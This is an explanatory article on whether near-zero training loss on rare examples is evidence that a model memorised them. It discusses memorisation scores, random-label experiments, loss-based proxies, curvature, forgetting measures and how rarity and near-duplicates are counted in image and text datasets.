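# Near-zero training loss on rare examples as evidence of memorisation

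## What the inference claims, and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a model has memorised a training example if it does well on that example only because the example was in the training set. Memorisation matters for privacy, because a model that has memorised part of a medical record or a private message may reveal it. It also matters for judging how a model will do on new cases. Researchers seldom observe memorisation directly. More often they infer it when an example is rare and the model's loss on it (a measure of error) is close to zero. The inference is often correct, but neither fact shows that the model needed the example, since it might have learned enough from the others.

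### Loss, error and overfitting

A model learns from training data, a collection of examples with their answers. CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, consists of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Researchers usually train a model on 50,000 of them and keep the other 10,000 as held-out data. These come from the same source, but the model never trains on them, so its performance on them indicates how it will do on new pictures. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the answer at each point is the next word or piece of a word.

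Training error is the share of training examples, or of a chosen group of them, that the model gets wrong. A classifier that mislabels 500 of the 50,000 training pictures has a training error of 1%. Training loss is a finer measure, because a classifier spreads probability over all ten classes before it picks one. The training loss of an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, in units called nats:

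loss = −ln p(right answer)

Assigning the right answer a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 nats, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and equal probabilities across ten classes give 2.30. The "right answer" here is the picture's label in the training data, even if that label is wrong.

The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on training data and on held-out data. A classifier that gets every training picture right and 86% of the held-out ones has a gap of 14 percentage points. Overfitting, which people often confuse with the generalisation gap, means fitting the training data in a way that makes held-out performance worse than it could have been. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who predicts from colour and softness whether a mango is good. Suppose the shopper has tasted twenty mangoes,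 and one was bad although it looked and felt ideal. A rule adjusted to exclude that mango fits all twenty but will wrongly reject good mangoes that resemble it.

A rule interpolates when it fits every training example, including noisy ones. Classical statistics gave reason to expect interpolation to lead to overfitting, but deep networks often interpolate and still do well on new data. The usual explanation is that they have a built-in preference for simple models, which Sterkenburg and colleagues argue is incomplete.

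### Rare examples and the long tail

A rare example has few others like it in the dataset. Large datasets tend to have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare but together make up a sizeable part of the data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes a class such as "bird" as a mixture of subpopulations, for instance one species seen from one angle or against one background. A few subpopulations contain most of the images, while a great many contain only one or two each.

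A singleton is an example that occurs exactly once or is the only one of its kind in the dataset. Singletons can be common. In one of Feldman's numerical illustrations, a dataset of 50,000 examples is drawn at random from 50,000 kinds, with the frequency of each kind proportional to one over its rank. About 17% of the draws are the only one of their kind. Feldman adds that these kinds, or subpopulations, depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data, so they need not match categories that a person would name. A picture that looks unique to a person may have many close neighbours in the features that a network uses.

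### The inference in three steps

Written out in full, the inference runs as follows.

1. The model fits the example: its training loss there is near zero.
2. The model could not have learned the answer from the rest of the data.
3. So the model memorised the example.

Near-zero training loss shows that a model predicts an example well, but not whether it stored the answer or derived it from a general pattern, because both can produce the same loss. To infer memorisation, researchers usually rely on the example's rarity, reasoning that the model had few similar examples to learn from. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) contains a typical instance of this inference. Its training data include ten character images that appear once each, and it reports training losses as low as 0.0004 under the heading "Memorization".

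Near-zero loss on a rare example is good evidence of memorisation in some cases and poor evidence in others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) discusses birthdays that appear exactly once in the training text. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model that hadn't trained on that mention could do little better than guess among 365 days, at a loss of about 5.9 nats. A model that gives the right date with near certainty has therefore memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) considers a training example that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. This example might also occur only once, and the model's loss on it might also be near zero, but a model that had learned to multiply could produce the digits without having trained on them.

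The same difficulty arises with ordinary text, though less clearly. According to *Position* (2026), a call for more research on how models change during training, models that appear to have memorised a passage after a single exposure are often reconstructing templated text or frequent patterns. Models can also memorise text that is not rare. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), a model trained in the standard way reached near-zero loss on stories repeated in its training set. Repetition is the obvious explanation for that result, but it cannot explain near-zero loss on a rare example, so the argument depends heavily on the second step.

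### The memorisation score

Feldman turned the second step into something measurable. Let A be a training procedure, S a dataset, and xᵢ and yᵢ the input and answer of example number i. Write h for the model that comes out of training. The memorisation score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], for h trained on S, − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ], for h trained on S without example i

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. For instance, one could train a hundred models with the example and a hundred without it, then compare how many in each group label it correctly. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5.

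A dataset might contain two photographs that are each the only one of their species. One shows a finch that closely resembles more common small birds, and the other shows a penguin. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on how views of the subject have changed, gives the penguin as an example of a bird unlike the rest. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Finch | Penguin |
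|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, trained with the photograph | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of a right answer, trained without it | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Memorisation score | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Both photographs are singletons, and the models fit both equally well. The two photographs differ only in the middle row, which comes from models that never trained on the photograph in question.

A good fit to a training example is necessary for a high memorisation score, but not sufficient. If the model always gets an example right after training on it, the score equals the chance of a wrong answer when the model is trained without it, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The score can never exceed the chance of a right answer after training on the example, so an example that the model usually gets wrong cannot have a high score.

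The score counts right and wrong answers over many training runs, whereas training loss depends on the probability that one model gives. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines memorisation in terms of loss, as the change in expected loss on an example when it is added to the training set. This definition compares the training loss with the counterfactual loss, which is the loss on the example for a model trained in the same way without it. If the probabilities in the table were the models' confidence in the right answer, both photographs would have a training loss of 0.01 nats, while the counterfactual losses would be 0.03 nats for the finch and 3.00 nats for the penguin.

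The comparison works because both groups of models train on the same kind of data. Whatever they would learn about the example from other examples cancels out, as *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, points out. But an exact calculation needs new training runs for every example, which *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) calls unfeasible, so researchers estimate the score from models trained on different subsets of the data.

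Feldman proved that the average score over a training set equals the generalisation gap in expectation, apart from a negligible difference due to training on one example fewer. A gap of 14 percentage points thus corresponds to an average score of about 0.14. This average describes the dataset but gives almost no information about a given picture in it, since 14% of the pictures might have a score of 1 and the rest 0, or every picture might have a score of 0.14. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of definitions, make this objection to earlier work that equated memorisation with the gap. They also insist that memorisation and overfitting are distinct. The training curves in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* support this distinction, as image generators began to reproduce their training pictures while their loss on held-out pictures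 was still falling.

### Random labels

No retraining is needed when an example's answer is random, because the other examples contain no information about it and the second step therefore holds by construction. A 2016 experiment based on this idea changed how researchers thought about deep networks.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers twice each, once on the true labels and once with a randomly drawn label for every picture. The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, and the training settings were the same both times. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. The results below come from Inception-type networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

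| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On random labels, test accuracy was necessarily no better than guessing. Surprisingly, the networks fitted a million arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Even with two common safeguards, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the networks reached 91.18% training accuracy on the random ImageNet labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the whole training set at every level of noise, while test error rose steadily towards 90%.

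A model that has not trained on a given randomly labelled CIFAR-10 picture has a one in ten chance of matching its label, so a perfectly fitted picture has a memorisation score of about 0.9. For randomly labelled ImageNet pictures, the average score is about 0.95. Near-zero training loss on a randomly labelled picture therefore proves memorisation.

The experiment showed that the networks could memorise an entire dataset, but not that they fit true labels the same way. The two CIFAR-10 networks had identical training accuracy, yet the one trained on true labels also classified 85.75% of unseen pictures correctly. By Feldman's relation, its average memorisation score would be roughly 0.14, so it could probably have classified most of its training pictures without training on them.

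A recent variant looks for memorisation in networks that learn from true labels. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, attached a second output to an ImageNet classifier and trained only that output to predict a random label for each picture. It got about 70% of them right, so the network's internal features must have carried a lot of information about individual pictures. They then penalised the network for making the random labels predictable. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that memorisation had gone with overfitting there. The same penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where memorisation had been useful.

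### How fitting noise differs from fitting real data

A year after the random-label experiment, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* whether networks treat real data the way they must treat noise. They trained a network from 100 different random starts, each time for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it classified some examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. With random inputs, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. If a network stored each example separately, all of them should be equally hard to learn, so the easy examples in real data suggest that the network learned patterns shared between examples.

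When Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the noise. They also found that dropout considerably slowed the fitting of random labels but did little harm to performance on real ones. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and do not fit real data by brute-force memorisation.

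That conclusion concerns whole datasets. Arpit and colleagues defined memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, so their definition can't be used to decide whether a network has memorised a particular real photograph. Feldman also objected to reading their dropout result as evidence that memorisation is unnecessary. Nearly all of their restrained networks still reached almost perfect training accuracy on the true labels, with test accuracy of at most 78%, so a good deal of memorisation must have remained. Only two techniques held training accuracy down, to around 97%, and they were also the only ones that lowered test accuracy along with the ability to fit noise.

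Later experiments with arithmetic support part of the 2017 account. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a small language model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong sums with every digit altered. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted problems, although it had trained only on wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong sums, and by the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly while still adding new numbers correctly. It fitted the uncorrupted sums just as well, but the rule of addition was enough to produce those.

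This order does not always hold. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), another study of arithmetic with some wrong answers, models fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones, and accuracy on new problems improved significantly only long after training accuracy had reached 100%. How early or late a model fits an example therefore does not reliably show whether it memorised the example or found the pattern.

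## How the loss on a single training example is measured

A reported near-zero loss may be an average over hundreds of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts one at a time. It may also have been measured before the model trained on the example. A low loss at the end of training can follow either a quick drop or a long run of wrong answers, and many researchers treat this difference as evidence about memorisation.

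### From loss to probability

Reversing the formula for training loss gives the probability of the right answer:

p(right answer) = e^(−loss)

| Loss (nats) | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.9996 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2.30 | 0.10 |
| 4.61 | 0.01 |

Researchers have no common standard for how low a loss must be to count as near zero. A classifier picks the right class whenever its loss on an example is below 0.69 nats, because that class then has more than half of the probability. It can therefore have zero training error while its losses are well above zero. Units can also cause confusion, since some papers on language models give loss in bits, and 0.1 bits is about 0.07 nats.

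The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its loss is the sum of their losses. Researchers usually report the average per token instead, which makes long texts look better predicted than they are. If a text of 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.01 nats, its total loss is 1 nat, and the model assigns the whole text a probability of about 0.37. For 1,000 tokens at the same average, the probability is about 1 in 22,000.

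An average can also hide high loss on the only tokens that matter. Suppose an email of 500 tokens consists of standard phrases apart from a ten-digit phone number, with each digit a separate token. A model might predict the standard phrases at 0.01 nats per token but do no better than chance on the digits, at 2.30 nats each. Its average loss on the email would be only 0.056 nats. If the model then memorised the number, so that the loss on each digit also fell to 0.01 nats, the average would fall to 0.01 nats. Both averages could be described as near zero, but the probability of the full number would have risen from one in ten billion to about 0.90.

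The same problem arises with batches, the groups of examples a model processes between weight updates. In a batch of 1,000 pictures with an average loss of 0.01 nats, a single picture could have a loss of almost 10 nats. A claim about one rare example needs the loss on that example and, for text, on the tokens that the model could not have guessed.

### Before or after the update

At each training step, the model makes predictions for a batch, and the software computes the loss and then changes the weights to reduce it. Training logs usually record this loss, so the logged figure for a batch comes from a model that has not yet learned from that batch. In *Forking*, a study of sudden overfitting in small language models, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed this convention for training loss but computed held-out loss after the update.

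During the first pass through the data, the logged training loss on an example is in effect a held-out loss, because it is computed before the model trains on that example. A near-zero value at that point is therefore evidence against memorisation, unless a copy of the example appeared in an earlier batch.

Experiments by Yu and colleagues show how much the meaning of the logged training loss changes after the first pass through the data. Their models had extra lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, and each pass took 337 steps. Training loss and held-out loss fell together during the first pass. On later passes, training loss kept falling while held-out loss stopped improving or rose, and the gap between them widened abruptly at the start of each pass. In models without the tables, the gap stayed small.

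They then excluded a random 2% of three-token contexts from the loss during the second pass. The gap for those contexts grew by 0.007 nats, compared with about 1 nat for similar contexts that remained in the loss. Almost all of the growth therefore came from training on the same contexts again.

To measure how well a model fits an example, researchers need to recompute the loss after the model has trained on it. They use a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from a particular step, and need to state which one because the fit can change greatly during training. In the addition experiment by Du and colleagues, for instance, the loss on the wrong sums must have been high at step 4,000, although it was low by the end.

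Dropout and data augmentation should be off when the loss is measured. Dropout randomly disables parts of the network, so a loss measured with it on is not the loss of the full network. Augmentation randomly alters the training pictures to make them more varied. In *Towards Memorization Estimation*, for example, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) randomly cropped and mirrored pictures during training but left them unaltered for testing. A loss logged during such training is measured on an altered copy of the picture, and the model may do better or worse on the original.

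### Loss over the course of training

A network that fits its training data ends with a low loss on nearly every example, memorised or not, so many researchers look at how the loss changed during training. The invented figures below continue the example of the finch, which resembles other birds in the dataset, and the penguin, which does not.

| Loss after pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
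| Finch | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| Penguin | 3.50 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 10.61 |

The final losses are identical, but the sums differ by a factor of more than six. Ravikumar and colleagues found this pattern in two groups of peacock photographs from ImageNet. The loss on the easy ones dropped quickly and stayed low, while the loss on the hard ones remained high for much longer before it fell. They proposed the sum as a measure of memorisation and called it cumulative sample loss:

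CSL(zᵢ) = ℓ(w₀, zᵢ) + ℓ(w₁, zᵢ) + … + ℓ(w_{T−1}, zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the example with its label, w_t stands for the model's weights at step t, ℓ is the loss, and T is the number of training steps. Taken literally, the formula requires the loss on every example at every step. In practice, the measure requires no extra loss computation if it uses the loss that training already computes once per pass for each example.

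A high loss early in training can serve as a rough substitute for a high counterfactual loss, on the assumption that until a model has fitted an example, its predictions for it depend mostly on what it has learned from other examples. Some evidence for this comes from consistency scores, which measure how well models predict an example that is absent from their training data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between these scores and the number of times a model classifies an example correctly during training.

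A high average loss combined with a low final loss is therefore a common sign of memorisation. But the substitute is imperfect, because a half-trained model may have a high loss on an example that it would later have learned to predict from the rest of the data.

Ravikumar and colleagues also proved a relation between cumulative loss and the memorisation score. For a group of examples,

average memorisation score ≤ (average CSL + β − ξ) / L

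where L is the largest possible loss, ξ is an offset that brings the right-hand side into a sensible range, and β is the most that removing one example can change the loss on any example. Since this is only an upper limit, a group with a low cumulative loss cannot contain much memorisation, but a group with a high one need not contain any. The use of β is also awkward. If β is small, removing an example hardly changes the model's loss on it, so strong memorisation is impossible from the outset. A second version of the result does without β. It assumes instead that a model trained without an example predicts it better, on average, than an untrained model does.

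*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) instead summarises an example's losses during training by their spread, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It reports that, among the 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the widest spread, a strong privacy attack could identify 61% as training data. Vulnerability to such an attack is related to memorisation but isn't the same as the memorisation score.

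### When the model learns the example

A simpler measure is the time at which a model learns an example. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, defined it as the first step from which the model's answer stays correct:

learning time(i) = the smallest j such that f_k(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every step k ≥ j

where f_k is the model just before update k. To save computation, they checked each picture only when it came up in a batch.

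Some researchers use the first correct answer instead, which can give a very different result. Suppose a model's answers over twelve passes, numbered from 0, are wrong in passes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8 and right in the others. The first correct answer comes in pass 3, but the answer stays correct only from pass 9. Ravikumar and colleagues found that the first-correct version was no better than guessing at picking out mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) used the stays-correct version with the same share of wrong labels, and it ranked a mislabelled picture as learned later than a correctly labelled one 74% of the time.

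On CIFAR-100, Kozal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between learning time and estimated memorisation scores. They also computed scores directly for 150 pictures by removing each one and retraining, and these scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the estimates. From these two results they inferred that learning time is also a good guide to the direct scores. The inference is weak, because correlations of 0.81 and 0.76 are compatible with a correlation as low as about 0.23 between learning time and the direct scores. When they compared these two measures, they found an association that they call moderate. Noise may have weakened it, since each direct score relied on one training run without the picture.

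Learning time also depends on the random start and the method used to update the network's weights. Maini and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between learning times from different random starts. With Adam, a popular update method, networks learned easy and hard examples at about the same time.

### Curvature of the loss around an example

Input loss curvature measures how unevenly the loss changes when one alters the example slightly. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, computed it by nudging every pixel up or down at random and recording how much the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels, changed. They repeated this for several random nudges and averaged over all passes:

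curvature(x) = average over passes t and nudges v of ‖∇L_t(x + hv) − ∇L_t(x)‖²

In this formula, L_t is the loss at pass t, ∇ is the gradient, v is a list of random +1s and −1s, and h is a small step size. A picture that the model fits as an exception tends to lie close to the boundary with another class, so small changes to it matter more. Consistent with this, Ravikumar and colleagues found that smaller alterations could change a network's answer on more heavily memorised pictures.

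In an early test, Garg and colleagues gave wrong labels to 1% of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and trained a network until it fitted every label. The mislabelled digits had some of the highest curvatures. In another test, they found errors that were already in standard datasets. When they trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 highest-curvature pictures in CIFAR-100 belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, such as the same child labelled "girl" and "baby".

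Published memorisation scores had missed these duplicates. Garg and colleagues suggest this may be because the thousands of models used to compute the scores did not train long enough to fit every example. If so, some disagreements between curvature and the scores are due to errors in the scores.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* also links curvature to memorisation theoretically, by giving an upper limit on how much an image generator has memorised a picture. When the model overfits, the leading term of this limit is 1.5 × κ × d², where d is the distance to the nearest other training picture and κ is the curvature around the picture in a model trained without it. Garg and colleagues instead measured curvature in a model trained with the picture.

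### Agreement with memorisation scores

Ravikumar and colleagues compared five measures with the memorisation scores that Feldman and Zhang estimated by training thousands of models in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). The measures were final loss, cumulative loss, curvature, loss sensitivity (the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input) and forgetting frequency (how often a right answer turns wrong during training). The table gives Pearson correlations. "Top" refers to the 5,000 most memorised pictures in CIFAR-100 and the 50,000 most memorised in ImageNet.

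| Measure | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, top | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Final loss correlated weakly with memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 and moderately on ImageNet. The correlation was positive, so the more memorised pictures tended to end training with slightly higher losses. Ranking training pictures by how close their loss was to zero would have put many of the least memorised ones at the top.

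Cumulative loss had the highest correlation with memorisation on both full datasets, but its correlation fell to 0.40 and 0.21 among the most memorised pictures. It can help to find a heavily memorised group, but it is a weak guide to which pictures within that group the model memorised most.

Several papers report cosine similarity instead of correlation, which gives higher figures. Cosine similarity does not subtract the averages, so it can be high for two lists of positive numbers that are barely related. For the most memorised ImageNet pictures, cumulative loss had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the scores but a correlation of 0.21. The same caution applies to the similarities of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet that Garg and colleagues report for curvature. An older method, which measured curvature only at the end of training and in a single direction, reached just 0.17 on CIFAR-100.

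Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, found that the average probability a network gave to the right label during training had a rank correlation with memorisation scores of −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100. The correlations are negative because networks were less confident, on average, about the examples they memorised. Curvature had rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.70, but computing it took about twice as long as training a new network.

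These measures can rank the examples in one dataset, but they cannot replace the memorisation score's scale from 0 to 1, and they provide no natural cut-off above which an example counts as memorised. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) points out that each measure has different units, so their raw values are not comparable. Cumulative loss also depends on how long training lasts.

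### Rare, difficult and mislabelled examples

A model may learn an example late because few others resemble it, because its label is wrong, or because the pattern behind it is complicated. A model often has to memorise rare and mislabelled examples, but it may eventually learn a complicated pattern from many examples. Maini and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with the more complex photographs of CIFAR-10 and gave 10% of each dataset the wrong label. The network learned a large share of the correctly labelled photographs as slowly as the mislabelled examples.

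To separate these cases, they introduced second-split forgetting. They divided the training data into two halves and trained a network on the first half until it classified every example correctly. They then continued training on the second half alone. The forgetting time of a first-half example is the pass through the second half after which the network never classifies that example correctly again.

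In artificial data, the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all. The second half of the data contains many correctly labelled frogs, which push the network towards the true label for a mislabelled frog. It contains few or no examples similar to a rare one, so the new training interferes with the rare example less. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the network forgot a mislabelled picture sooner than a correctly labelled one 94% of the time. Forgetting time was also more stable than learning time, with a correlation of 0.81 between random starts.

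However, forgetting time is a poor measure of rarity. In a version of CIFAR-100 with subgroups of 32 to 500 pictures, subgroup size had little relation to forgetting time but a strong relation to learning time. The method also fails when the mislabelled examples come from rare groups. Maini and colleagues found that the network forgot these about as slowly as genuine rare examples. If the second round of training uses very small updates, the network may fit the new data without forgetting anything.

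Comparisons between methods conflict. With 1% wrong labels on CIFAR-100, Garg and colleagues found that second-split forgetting ranked a mislabelled picture above a correctly labelled one 95% of the time, against 91% for curvature. Ravikumar and colleagues found the reverse, with 89% for forgetting and 99% for both curvature and cumulative loss. A high percentage doesn't show that a measure can tell wrong labels from unusual but valid examples, because most of the correctly labelled pictures are ordinary.

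Misleading backgrounds cause another kind of error. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Networks learn the background before they learn the bird. For a simplified network with two classes, Fazla and Hashemi proved that early in training the loss is below 0.69 nats on birds with the usual background and above it on birds with the opposite background, however easy the bird is to recognise. A loss of 0.69 nats is what a network gets by giving each class a probability of one half. A common landbird photographed over water can therefore have a high cumulative loss and a final loss near zero, even if the network eventually learned to recognise it from other photographs of the same species.

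## How an example is judged to be rare

How often an example occurs in a dataset depends on what counts as an occurrence. For a text, an occurrence could be an exact copy of the whole document, a copy of one passage, an edited version, a translation or another statement of the same fact. For a picture, an occurrence is usually another member of the same subpopulation, which is harder to define. Inferring memorisation from near-zero loss requires a count that reflects what the model could have learned from the rest of the data, and the easiest counts often do not.

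### Whole texts and passages

Developers and researchers have no standard unit for matching an example against training data. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters to decide whether a text was in GPT-4's training data, while Meta looked for runs of eight shared tokens for Llama 3. The cut-off for how often a rare example can occur also varies. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) splits the 32-token passages that the Pythia language models can reproduce into those that occur more than five times and those that don't, so the less frequent group includes passages with up to five copies.

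How rare an example appears also depends on which parts of the training data are searched. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an Estonian medical text that a multilingual model partly reproduced. The text occurred three times in the Estonian part of the training data, twice more among texts paired with translations, and again in translated versions in other languages.

A text that occurs only once can still consist almost entirely of common passages. Suppose a program file opens with a standard licence of 200 tokens, and the same licence appears in 500 other files with only the year and the owner's name, six tokens in all, changed. A search for the whole notice finds one copy, but a search for any passage without those six tokens finds 501. A near-zero loss on the other 194 tokens is therefore no evidence that the model memorised this particular notice.

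Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how common such cases are. They had three language models write 10,000 texts each without a prompt, then searched each model's full training data for matching passages. When a text shared a passage of at least 50 tokens with the training data, they counted how often the longest such passage occurred there, and how often its first 50 tokens did.

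| Model and training data | First 50 tokens occur once | First 50 tokens occur 100 times or more | Whole passage occurs once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, openly licensed English text | 18% | 40% | 50% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish text | 20% | 6% | 52% |
| OLMo 3, mostly web pages | 0% | 31% | 1% |

If the opening of a passage occurs only once in the training data, the whole passage can occur only once too. So for Comma, about 32% of the copied passages occurred once as a whole but had first 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere. The figures for OLMo 3 are low because its training data often contain several near-identical documents in a row.

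Much of the copied text was licences, code and templates, but some of it was uncommon. When Barmina and colleagues counted only passages whose first 50 tokens occur once, they found a long match in 6.6% of Comma's unprompted texts and in 5.1% of those prompted with the opening of a training document. These counts cover only exact matches, so a passage that occurs once might still have many slightly different versions.

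### Near-duplicates

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested how much such versions matter in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. For each of a set of 100-token strings, they tossed a coin to decide whether to add it, along with altered versions of it (near-duplicates), to the training data of four small language models. They measured how well a privacy attack could tell the included strings from the excluded ones, and how many exact copies would have made the attack equally successful. Dividing that number by the number of near-duplicates gives how many exact copies each near-duplicate is worth.

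| Change in each near-duplicate | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| Random token after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Different tokens in 10% of positions | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Reversed order for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| Different tokens in 50% of positions | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

By this measure, a string that occurs once but has ten near-duplicates, each with a tenth of its tokens changed, is about as exposed as a string with seven exact copies. If the model has a low loss on the first string, it may well have memorised the wording, but it could have learned it from the near-duplicates. The string's own memorisation score might then be close to zero.

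Near-duplicates are common in real training data, at least for text that also has exact copies. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that each passage had about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits per 100 tokens, and more than 20,000 within 50. Wikipedia articles on French communes, for instance, follow one template and differ mainly in the name and a few facts. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) had earlier found that almost 30% of duplicated passages in another collection, the Pile, also had a version with at most four tokens changed.

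Both searches started from passages with exact copies, and Shilov and colleagues did not expect randomly chosen passages to have many near-duplicates. Their counts therefore show that exact matching can badly underestimate repetition, but they do not show how often a text that occurs once has near-duplicates. A rarity count could include near-duplicates by using the rule in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which treats a sequence as part of the training data if some training sequence of the same length lies within a chosen edit distance.

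### What is rare for the model

Edit distance cannot match a text with its translation, but a model might learn much the same from both. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing gradients, which give the direction in which training on a text would change the model's weights. They paired 1,000 educational web texts with altered copies and with translations into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, some pairs had gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models the pairs' gradients were consistently more alike. Kazdan and colleagues call two texts effective duplicates for a model if their gradients are nearly parallel, so a text that is rare for a small model can be a near-repeat for a larger one.

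This seems to conflict with the planted-string experiment, where paraphrases had a small effect that grew with the number of words they shared with the original, but the two experiments measured different things. Texts with similar gradients push a model in similar directions, which might teach it the same facts without the exact wording. Shilov and colleagues add that larger models trained from scratch may rely more on meaning. Until someone tests that, shared wording is the better guide to whether other texts could explain a low loss on a particular string.

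Judging rarity depends even more on the model for pictures than for text, because pictures have no wording to compare. The features that define Feldman's subpopulations are often fairly low-level, so a human label such as "rare bird" can mislead in either direction. A rare finch may have many neighbours among other small birds, while a pigeon photographed from directly below might have no close neighbours, even in a dataset full of pigeons. Counting the pictures in each class would not show that the pigeon picture is unusual. Li and colleagues distinguish rare classes from atypical examples within a class, and note that research on trustworthy machine learning has long concentrated on rare classes.

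### Consistency scores

Instead of counting neighbours, one can measure how well the rest of the data supports an example. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning*, defined the consistency score for this purpose:

C(x, y) = the chance that a model answers y on input x, averaged over random training sets of size n that do not contain x

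English past-tense verbs illustrate the range of scores. "Kissed" follows a rule that thousands of other verbs follow, so it would have a high score. "Sang" shares its pattern with a few verbs, such as "rang" and "sprang", while "went" has no similar verbs to support it.

The score, C, closely resembles the second term of Feldman's memorisation score, except that the models train on random subsets of a chosen size. If a model always fits an example after training on it, the example's memorisation score is roughly 1 − C.

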